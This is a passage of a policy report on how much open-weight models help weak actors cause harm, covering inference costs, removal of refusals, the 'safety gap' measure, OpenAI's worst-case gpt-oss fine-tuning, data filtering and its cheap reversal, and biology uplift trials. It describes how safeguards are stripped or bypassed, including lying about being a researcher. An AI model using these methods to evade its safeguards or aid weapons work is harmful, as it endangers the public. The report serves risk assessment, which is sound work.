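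| Budget | Output tokens at $15 per million | Rental of eight B300s | Running 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 67 million | 11 hours | 2 minutes |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | 3.3 billion | 24 days | Under 2 hours |
| $50,000 to $1 million | 67 billion | 16 months | 37 hours |
| $1 million to $10 million | 667 billion | 13 years | 15 days |

An actor with $1,000 can afford more than 30 of the million-token conversations but can run the fleet for only two minutes. A harm that needs the fleet for a week costs about $4.5 million, far more than a weak actor has. With an intermediate budget of $50,000, an actor could keep a dozen agents writing at 50 tokens a second for about two months.

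Real actors would have less to spend on tokens than the table suggests, since they also need equipment, travel and somewhere to live. Zhang also considers attributes other than money, and gives the example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or infrastructure but a good deal of expertise and time. If such a group owns a modest machine, it can use that time to run the machine on a problem for months. If it pays a hosting company instead, spreading 43.2 billion tokens over a year rather than a day saves money only if prices fall.

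The prices an actor faces depend on his technical skill. Zhang's least skilled actor can only type requests into existing services, while an actor one tier up can run a model on machines he controls. Rental prices therefore matter to the least skilled actor only if someone else sets up the machine for him.

### Whether inference scaling makes open weights matter less

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that expensive inference makes open weights less important. Developers can make a model more capable by spending more on training or by using more computing on each task after release, which Ord calls scaling inference at deployment. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the gains from training but has to pay for the extra inference. If most gains come from inference at deployment, open weights become less useful to ordinary users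 and less dangerous in the hands of malicious ones.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of scaling, in which each tenfold increase in inference counts for 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the main and most expensive stage of training:

effective tenfold increases = tenfold increases in pre-training + 0.7 × tenfold increases in inference

A hundredfold increase in inference computing is therefore worth about a 25-fold increase in pre-training computing (10^1.4). If a developer got that improvement through inference alone, anyone who downloaded the published weights would have to pay for the extra computing to get the same improvement. Users with more money would get better answers. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would also have to pay for the computing.

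Ord's conclusion holds if pre-training has stalled or slowed and most new ability comes from inference at deployment. Ord expects a more ambiguous result if developers use inference during training instead. A developer can run a model with a lot of inference, collect its best answers, and train a new model to produce them with less. The improvement is then in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it.

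Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google DeepMind trained this way. With a long search before each move, its final version had an estimated rating of 5,185, far above any human. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had moved much of the skill into the network, but a large part of the program's advantage still depended on computing during the game.

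Kimi K3 falls between Ord's two pure cases. It always reasons before answering, so its users pay for inference at deployment. Moonshot reports its test scores at the highest reasoning setting, so a person who can afford only short reasoning should not expect the same performance. But Moonshot trained the ability to reason into the weights it published. K3 also has nearly three trillion parameters, compared with the roughly one trillion Ord uses for a GPT-4-level model, which doesn't suggest that developers have stopped building larger models. A release like this one gives users a lot of ability that the developer paid to train, though they still have to pay for the longer reasoning that produces the best results.

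The argument is weakest for harms that need little inference. Suppose a useful set of instructions takes 10,000 tokens, which costs 15 cents at K3's price. If the model needs a hundred times as much reasoning to get the instructions right, the cost rises to $15, which is still too little to stop anyone.

Ord recognises a version of this problem in laws that regulate models by the computing used to train them. Someone could use an enormous amount of inference on a few important tasks, and so get the performance of a more powerful model from one that the law doesn't cover. A weak actor with a single difficult question is in this position. Increasing the inference for a 10,000-token answer 100,000-fold would take a billion tokens and cost $15,000 at K3's price, which is within the second of Zhang's tiers. Ord notes that many methods stop improving long before that point, and that extra inference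 helps most when a task takes many steps or has answers that someone can check. The actor could therefore afford to try, but might get little for his $15,000.

Ord's argument is much stronger for harms that involve thousands of long tasks. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same budget pays for a hundredth as many tasks, which is a serious obstacle to an actor who needs a large fleet.

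In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, considers the shift to inference good news for preventing misuse in the short term. He writes that people who worry about misuse usually imagine highly malicious actors with little money, who would readily run a cheap open model but would not spend heavily on infrastructure. If the best results need a large cluster, he argues, these actors have to go through one of the few companies that own one, and those companies have good safeguards, legal obligations and strong commercial reasons not to help criminals.

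Leicht expects the relief to be temporary, because costs will fall and less careful operators will be able to offer the same abilities. He worries that lawmakers will write broad exemptions for open models while the danger looks small, and then fail to revise them. He also worries that governments, with only a few clusters to watch, may be tempted to set up surveillance that they will not give up later.

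Leicht wrote before OpenAI released its o3 model, and part of his argument is already out of date. He expected a few well-guarded services to control access to leading models. Now anyone can publish a very large open-weight model, a company such as Doubleword can sell access to it by the token, and a customer can rent a machine for an afternoon. A person with $100 can use K3 without owning a cluster, but they still need to find a host or cloud company that will accept them. Leicht's point about control therefore now depends largely on how well those companies check their customers.

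Leicht's case, like Ord's, doesn't cover harms that have always been cheap to commit. Someone making sexual images of a classmate never needed a leading model or a large cluster, so they would be unaffected if the best models became a hundred times more expensive to run.

### Whether size protects the public

In November 2026 the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, released the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for developers (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It says the risk from the largest open-weight models is "concentrated among well-resourced actors" because these models take a lot of computing and expertise to run and retrain. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that tracks terrorists' use of AI, disagrees. It regards a model's size as a logistics barrier that falls once someone hosts the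 model for others.

The K3 figures support part of each position. Few weak actors could buy the hardware, and many would struggle to set up a machine with eight GPUs even if they could afford to rent one. But they could still use a model that somebody else has set up. Once a host sells access, the entry cost falls from hundreds of thousands of dollars to the price of one request.

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers who work on a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. They also give the best reason to doubt their own statement, which is that ordinary users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a more capable group can do it and release the result for everyone.

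Sharing a copy of a model with its refusals removed works better for small models than for the largest ones. The refusals only have to be removed once, and one person can do it for everyone else. But the modified copy of a model like K3 is as large as the original, and someone with a laptop can't run a model that needs eight B300s. He still depends on a host willing to run the modified version, or on a friend who can rent the machines.

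A model's size therefore gives the most protection when the actor is unskilled and no host offers a modified copy. It gives much less against someone who has a few hundred dollars and knows how to run a model on a rented machine. An assessor can tell which situation applies to a release by checking whether anyone sells access to a version without refusals, what they charge, and whether that version performs as well as the original. If such a service exists, the assessor should base the estimate on its price instead of the cost of GPUs.

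## Testing what a model will tell someone once its refusals are removed

An affordable open-weight model with its refusals removed helps a weak actor only if its answers are better than what he could find elsewhere. Developers usually test the version they publish, which still refuses many dangerous requests. An attacker can remove those refusals, so an assessor has to test the model without them as well.

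### Why scores with refusals intact mislead

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a small amount of further training is enough to remove refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

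The technical report for an open model, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives results for four models tested with their refusals intact. On 194 directly malicious requests, Kimi K3 fully refused 70%, GLM-5.2 72%, and K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 58% each. These figures help in judging how thoroughly each developer trained its model to refuse, but not in predicting which model would help an attacker most after he had removed the refusals.

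Testing a model with its safeguards in place and testing it with them bypassed can give opposite results. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) warns that retraining a model on harmless material can weaken them. A company that adapts a model for ordinary work might then publish the result or sell access to it, and a weak actor could use it without any technical skill. The paper also reports no sign, in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed by July 2025, that any of the three had tested its models with the refusals removed.

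### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two versions of a model the safety gap. They estimate it from two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on technical questions × share of dangerous requests answered

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without refusals − effective dangerous capability with refusals

The accuracy score comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions are harmless in themselves. The share of dangerous requests answered comes from a separate set of openly harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons. A model with 85% accuracy that answers 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If it answers 95% of them after someone removes its refusals, it scores 0.81, a gap of 0.77.

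In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy at any size, but it raised compliance from typically below 5% in the published versions to as much as 95%. The larger models therefore had larger safety gaps. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

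Nearly all the published Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. Someone who tested only those versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to one 405 times larger.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make its other answers worse. One method made answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less effect on larger models, but another left their quality almost unchanged. The largest model was the hardest to modify, and with eight H100 chips Dombrowski and colleagues could retrain only a compressed copy of it. So in these two families, the gap is widest in the models that a weak actor would find hardest to modify and run himself.

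The measure combines compliance with dangerous questions and accuracy on harmless ones, so it will be too high if a model is worse at answering the dangerous ones. It also makes small models look more capable than they are, because each WMDP question has four options and a model that knew nothing and never refused would score about 0.25. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest Llama's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge, and the real difference between small and large models is probably bigger than the difference in their scores.

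### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published on 5 August 2025, is the most thorough test of this kind that a developer has described. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They trained it to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges.

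They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. The results are therefore an estimate of what a weak actor might get if a much stronger group like this did the work and shared the modified model.

They compared the retrained model with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger precautions. A model rated High in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did on the biology tests.

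| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
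| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four outside tests, averaged | Virology, molecular biology and related skills | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |

The free-response test is the clearest case of refusals hiding ability. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The retrained version was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

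Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and every version scored below o3. On simulated networks that require a long chain of steps, every model tested, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws in private, but would probably get caught first when breaking into a live system.

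OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the retraining tests, according to OpenAI's model card, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models was uneven, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. The others would probably have scored higher if they had been retrained too, and gpt-oss would then have appeared to add less. This supports the decision to release gpt-oss, but also means the study underestimated what attackers could already do with the other models.

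METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days using data it could obtain, so METR had little room to propose a different kind of test.

Scoring below o3 was also less reassuring than it sounds. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Written answers don't establish that a novice could do the laboratory work, but the results show that a model could beat most experts on a written test and still fall below OpenAI's threshold.

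Open models have since improved far beyond that comparison, most clearly in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open model matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest. In July AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on such tasks, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. The gpt-oss study remains a good example of how to test a model, but its finding of a small added risk applies to one release in August 2025.

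### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

OpenAI tested one model in depth. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism launched at the United Nations on 1 July 2026, instead put a range of simple requests to 27 models. Four were closed and 23 had open weights, from 7 billion parameters to the largest available. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses covering 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. Each test was a single question and answer, with no attempt to get round a refusal.

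The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then gave the content anyway. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so open-weight models don't always refuse less than closed ones. But Falcon3's ranking doesn't apply to a copy whose refusals have been removed.

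The testers also varied the stated reason for each request while keeping the technical content the same. The models complied 17% of the time when the testers said they intended to cause harm, and 42% of the time when they claimed to be researchers. Two of the models were modified versions, already circulating publicly, that had their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

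For a weak actor, the 42% figure for lying about his purpose matters at least as much as the 100% figure for removing refusals. Lying takes no money or technical skill, and it works on some closed models too. Removing refusals might roughly double his chance of getting an answer compared with lying, though two stripped models are too few for a reliable estimate.

Compliance measures only whether a model answers. A small model with its refusals removed could answer every request and get most of the answers wrong. To estimate how useful the answers were, the testers had software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. They then graded how much the model's response added. About a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond what the searches found.

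Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was available online. Nine produced material that the testers judged accurate and usable. Each model gave about 90 responses on average, so it had many chances to produce such an answer, but a bad actor may need only one that is accurate.

The comparison with search is better than asserting that the information is already online, but it probably understates how much a model helps someone who is bad at searching.

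Single questions probably understate how much help a persistent person would get, because real users can ask again after a refusal and ask for clarification. But an answer that earns a high grade may still leave out something that matters in practice. The pilot also covered only about a sixth of the listed kinds of misuse, and an average across 27 models counts a rarely used model as much as a popular one. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to evaluate open models better and the companies that distribute them to apply controls. It does not propose banning the models on the basis of these results.

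### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If further training can strip out refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start, because removing it later has worked poorly. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. *Selective Capability Removal* tested several such methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. No method removed the target skill, left other skills intact and resisted tampering all at once.

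In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead. They listed terms from 24,453 biology documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the text from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version kept flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless, so it removed only about 5% of the text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

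The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. On a version of the WMDP biology test designed to prevent guessing from the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, these models were small and the filter also removed many harmless documents, so a leading model for scientists might lose more of its abilities.

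The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable collection of text and knows how to retrain a model. Many weak actors would find those requirements harder to meet than the cost, unless someone else retrained the model and shared it.

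A newer method, described in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), makes removed knowledge even harder to restore. It suppressed medical knowledge throughout training, in addition to filtering the data. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, restoring their knowledge would still cost at most about $2,000. Larger models cost more to retrain, so the method might be a more serious obstacle there, but these experiments don't establish that.

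Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions along with passages from scientific papers containing the answers, and the filtered models could use them. They point out that a person who can find the passage already has the information, which limits how much the model adds. That is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less reassuring if the person has a pile of papers and needs help understanding them. Combining the filter with another safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

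How much the developer filters also matters. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found that the two performed about the same in biology. Half of a large body of biology text may well be enough for a model to learn the subject.

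Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it gives lasting protection when a developer removes a whole scientific field, but not when the developer is trying to remove a simple tendency such as writing abusive text. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore most promising for biological weapons, and there is little reason to expect it to prevent fraud or harassment.

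### Filtering in open biology models

Some open-weight models process biological sequences rather than ordinary language. A protein language model, for instance, learns patterns in proteins and can help predict the effect of a mutation. Developers of several such models have left viral sequences out of the training data. If that filtering fails, a shortage of computing offers little protection, because these models are often small enough to run cheaply.

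Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected how well they did on other proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on the viral task, but 99% as much on the non-viral task.

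The loss was uneven, however. Retroviruses accounted for most of it, and some other virus families showed almost none in the tests. An average across all viruses would therefore make the filter look better than it is.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. Most of the necessary sequences are public, so an attacker could find the data more easily than for an ordinary language model. The computing needed rose at least 32-fold when the model grew 20-fold, from 150 million parameters to 3 billion. Filtering might therefore protect much larger biology models better, although Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model.

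The tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody has worked out how scores on them relate to the risk of harm. A person without laboratory training might not know what to do with a better prediction. The ease of undoing the filter is therefore stronger evidence against relying on filters than evidence that these models are dangerous when weak actors use them.

### How an assessor can get the answer wrong

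A model may score low because the tester failed to draw out the most it can do. Drawing this out, through better instructions, software tools or further training, is called elicitation. In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology. Letting the model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. An assessor who had tried only that last method might have concluded that the model could do no better. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that testers of open biology models had not yet tried some simple ways of checking for hidden knowledge.

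Weak elicitation can distort a comparison in either direction. A release looks more dangerous than it is if the tester works hard on it but not on the older models, and safer if the tester does the reverse. The effort should also match the question. The tester should use a small budget and common tools to find out what a weak actor could do alone, but needs something closer to OpenAI's approach to find out what that actor might eventually download from someone more skilled. Even that result can become outdated, because people may draw out new abilities years after release.

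Another mistake is to rely on a test that has become too easy. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' biological abilities, reports that leading models have passed its human-expert baselines. Suppose an older model scores 96% on such a test and a new one scores 97%. The new model might be only slightly better, or it might be far better at harder problems that the test doesn't include. An assessor therefore can't conclude from the one-point difference that the release adds almost nothing.

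The assessor may also give credit for answers that are fluent but wrong. In the safety-gap study, the software that graded answers to dangerous requests checked whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. A long procedure can look convincing and still fail because of one mistake. If it has ten steps and the model independently gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

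Expert graders can catch many such mistakes, particularly on problems whose solutions are not online. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from this kind of problem by having scientists write up procedures they had carried out themselves, with a deliberate error and a description of what went wrong as a result. But measuring how much a model's answers would help someone takes trials with human participants, because a user may notice that a wrong answer has failed and ask again, or may be unable to follow a correct one.

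## Testing whether the help changes what a person can do

Even a mostly correct answer from a model may not help a novice, who may misunderstand it, miss an error in it, or have no laboratory to try it in. Researchers can measure how much a model improves people's results, which they call uplift, by giving people a task, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing how they do. Most public trials of this kind are about biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic.

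### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit people similar to the actors they are worried about, such as novices if the concern is a loner with no training. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The baseline group can use search engines, videos and other ordinary websites, and the other group can use all of that plus the model. If people could choose their own group, the most enthusiastic might all choose the model, and the researchers could mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for uplift from the model.

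Nobody can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so the task has to be a harmless one that needs similar skills. Ideally, graders who don't know which group a person belonged to judge the results against a standard fixed in advance. A common measure is:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

If 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% succeed without it, the uplift ratio is 2. The ratio would also be 2 if the rates were 2% and 1%, so an assessor needs both rates.

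Small trials can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and each group has ten people. The internet-only group would still do at least as well as the group with the model 38% of the time. Trials need more people when success is rarer.

### Trials of written plans

The cheapest trials ask people to write a plan, which experts then grade. In an early one, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that RAND had 15 teams and found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The teams had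 to contend with the models' refusals, so the study is poor evidence about models that don't refuse.

AI developers have since run their own trials. The four in the table all used closed models.

| Developer and model | Participants | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 experts and 50 students | Slightly more accurate, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
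| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | A small group of novices | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 biologists at PhD level | Average score of 0.64 against 0.37 |

These trials used different tasks and scoring, so the numbers don't form a single trend. Still, the 2024 trials found no clear effect, and the later ones found one. The Claude Opus 4 result was one reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to that model. Even with Mythos Preview, the graders did not consider the best plans fully viable.

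In a larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of problems that can be completed entirely on a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

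Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so novices were not using all the help available. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported getting sensitive information without much difficulty.

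The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, some of them had tested language models before, and everyone knew which condition they were in. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, so mid-2025 models clearly helped novices on this kind of task.

### The randomised laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested whether the help carried over to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields, so some knew more theory than "novice" suggests. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks that model the process of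 making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous exchanges) switched off. Nobody received a protocol or training on the equipment. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

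The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). Models looked more useful on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

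Too few people finished the whole sequence for the trial to measure the models' effect on it precisely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

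They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most plausible reading is that AI helps modestly. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into competent virologists, but it does not establish that the models had no effect.

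### Why written and laboratory results differ

Both studies used models from the same three companies and the same period, so better models don't explain why one found a fourfold improvement and the other a small, uncertain one. A novice can answer a multiple-choice question by copying the model's correct answer, but laboratory work also requires carrying out the answer over days and noticing if something is going wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

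Bad advice also played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people with models as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate for the physical work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

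Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, according to the same analysis. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose the right materials may also be more careful in the lab. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 still failed.

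Results from the UK's AISI are less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes findings from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. Non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute tested this in a real laboratory. Novices with a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These findings are compatible with Active Site's result, since writing a feasible protocol is only part of the work and some of Active Site's novices succeeded too.

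*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. An assessor who has only a written trial should treat a fourfold improvement in it as evidence about planning, not as a fourfold increase in an attacker's overall chance of success.

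### Applying the results to open-weight models

Every trial described so far that names its models used closed ones. Reflection AI, an American developer, ran one with open-weight models before releasing its own model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that ten people used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. None had studied science or technology. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the assigned model. Scientists had already reconstructed the virus and published their work. An expert graded the plans on 14 points.

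The average score was 6.6 with K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Eight of the ten K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. It had no internet-only group, so it compared the two models but didn't measure how much either one helped. If one novice in ten could write a good plan with K3, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time. The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the average score, since one capable attacker may be enough. Beam's lower score might partly reflect its refusals. In a separate test, it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while K3 refused no more than 35.9%, and an attacker could remove those refusals.

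Evidence about chemical weapons is thinner still. Reflection AI rated Beam's chemical risk as limited, based on an outside evaluation and 408 multiple-choice questions. Beam answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, while the best open-weight model in the comparison scored 78.2%. Those scores measure the models' knowledge of chemistry, not what a person can do with their help. An assessor shouldn't apply the biology results to chemistry without a separate trial, because making a chemical safely takes different skills and materials from those in the biology trials.

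For most open-weight models, the assessor has to rely on a trial of a closed model with similar abilities. The two models should be compared on tests of the relevant kind of help, not on a general index. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, scored 43.8% on the virology troubleshooting test. On a text-only version of that test, Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, Beam 52% and GLM-5.2 56.4%. The versions differ, but experts scored about 21% to 22% on both, so these open-weight models are probably better than o3 at giving this kind of advice.

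*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) found a similar result when it compared answers to one ordinary laboratory question. An expert gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% each at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person cannot show which model is best, but the refusal illustrates why a biologist or an attacker might switch to an open-weight model.

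The assessor also needs to check the conditions of the closed-model trial. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers, so its participants worked in conditions fairly close to using an open-weight model. If a trial leaves all the safeguards on, a modified open-weight model could help people more than the trial suggests. It could help them less if the participants had tools that the open-weight model lacks, such as the ability to examine photographs of a failed experiment.

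Positive results carry over to other models better than negative ones. If a closed model gives novices substantial uplift, an open-weight model that matches it on the relevant tests probably will too. But Active Site's negative result is weak evidence about models better than those of mid-2025, and novices may also have become better at using AI since then.

Trial results can also arrive too late. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its paper appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. If open-weight models lag about four months behind closed ones, open-weight models comparable to those tested would already have been available. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes running large trials about twice a year, with faster tests in between. If a trial finds a problem, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards. The co-author acknowledges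 that this plan doesn't work for releases that can't be rolled back, which include open weights. Developers of open-weight models therefore need the results before they release the weights. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so smaller developers would probably have to share the expense.

### Hands-on skill, materials and equipment

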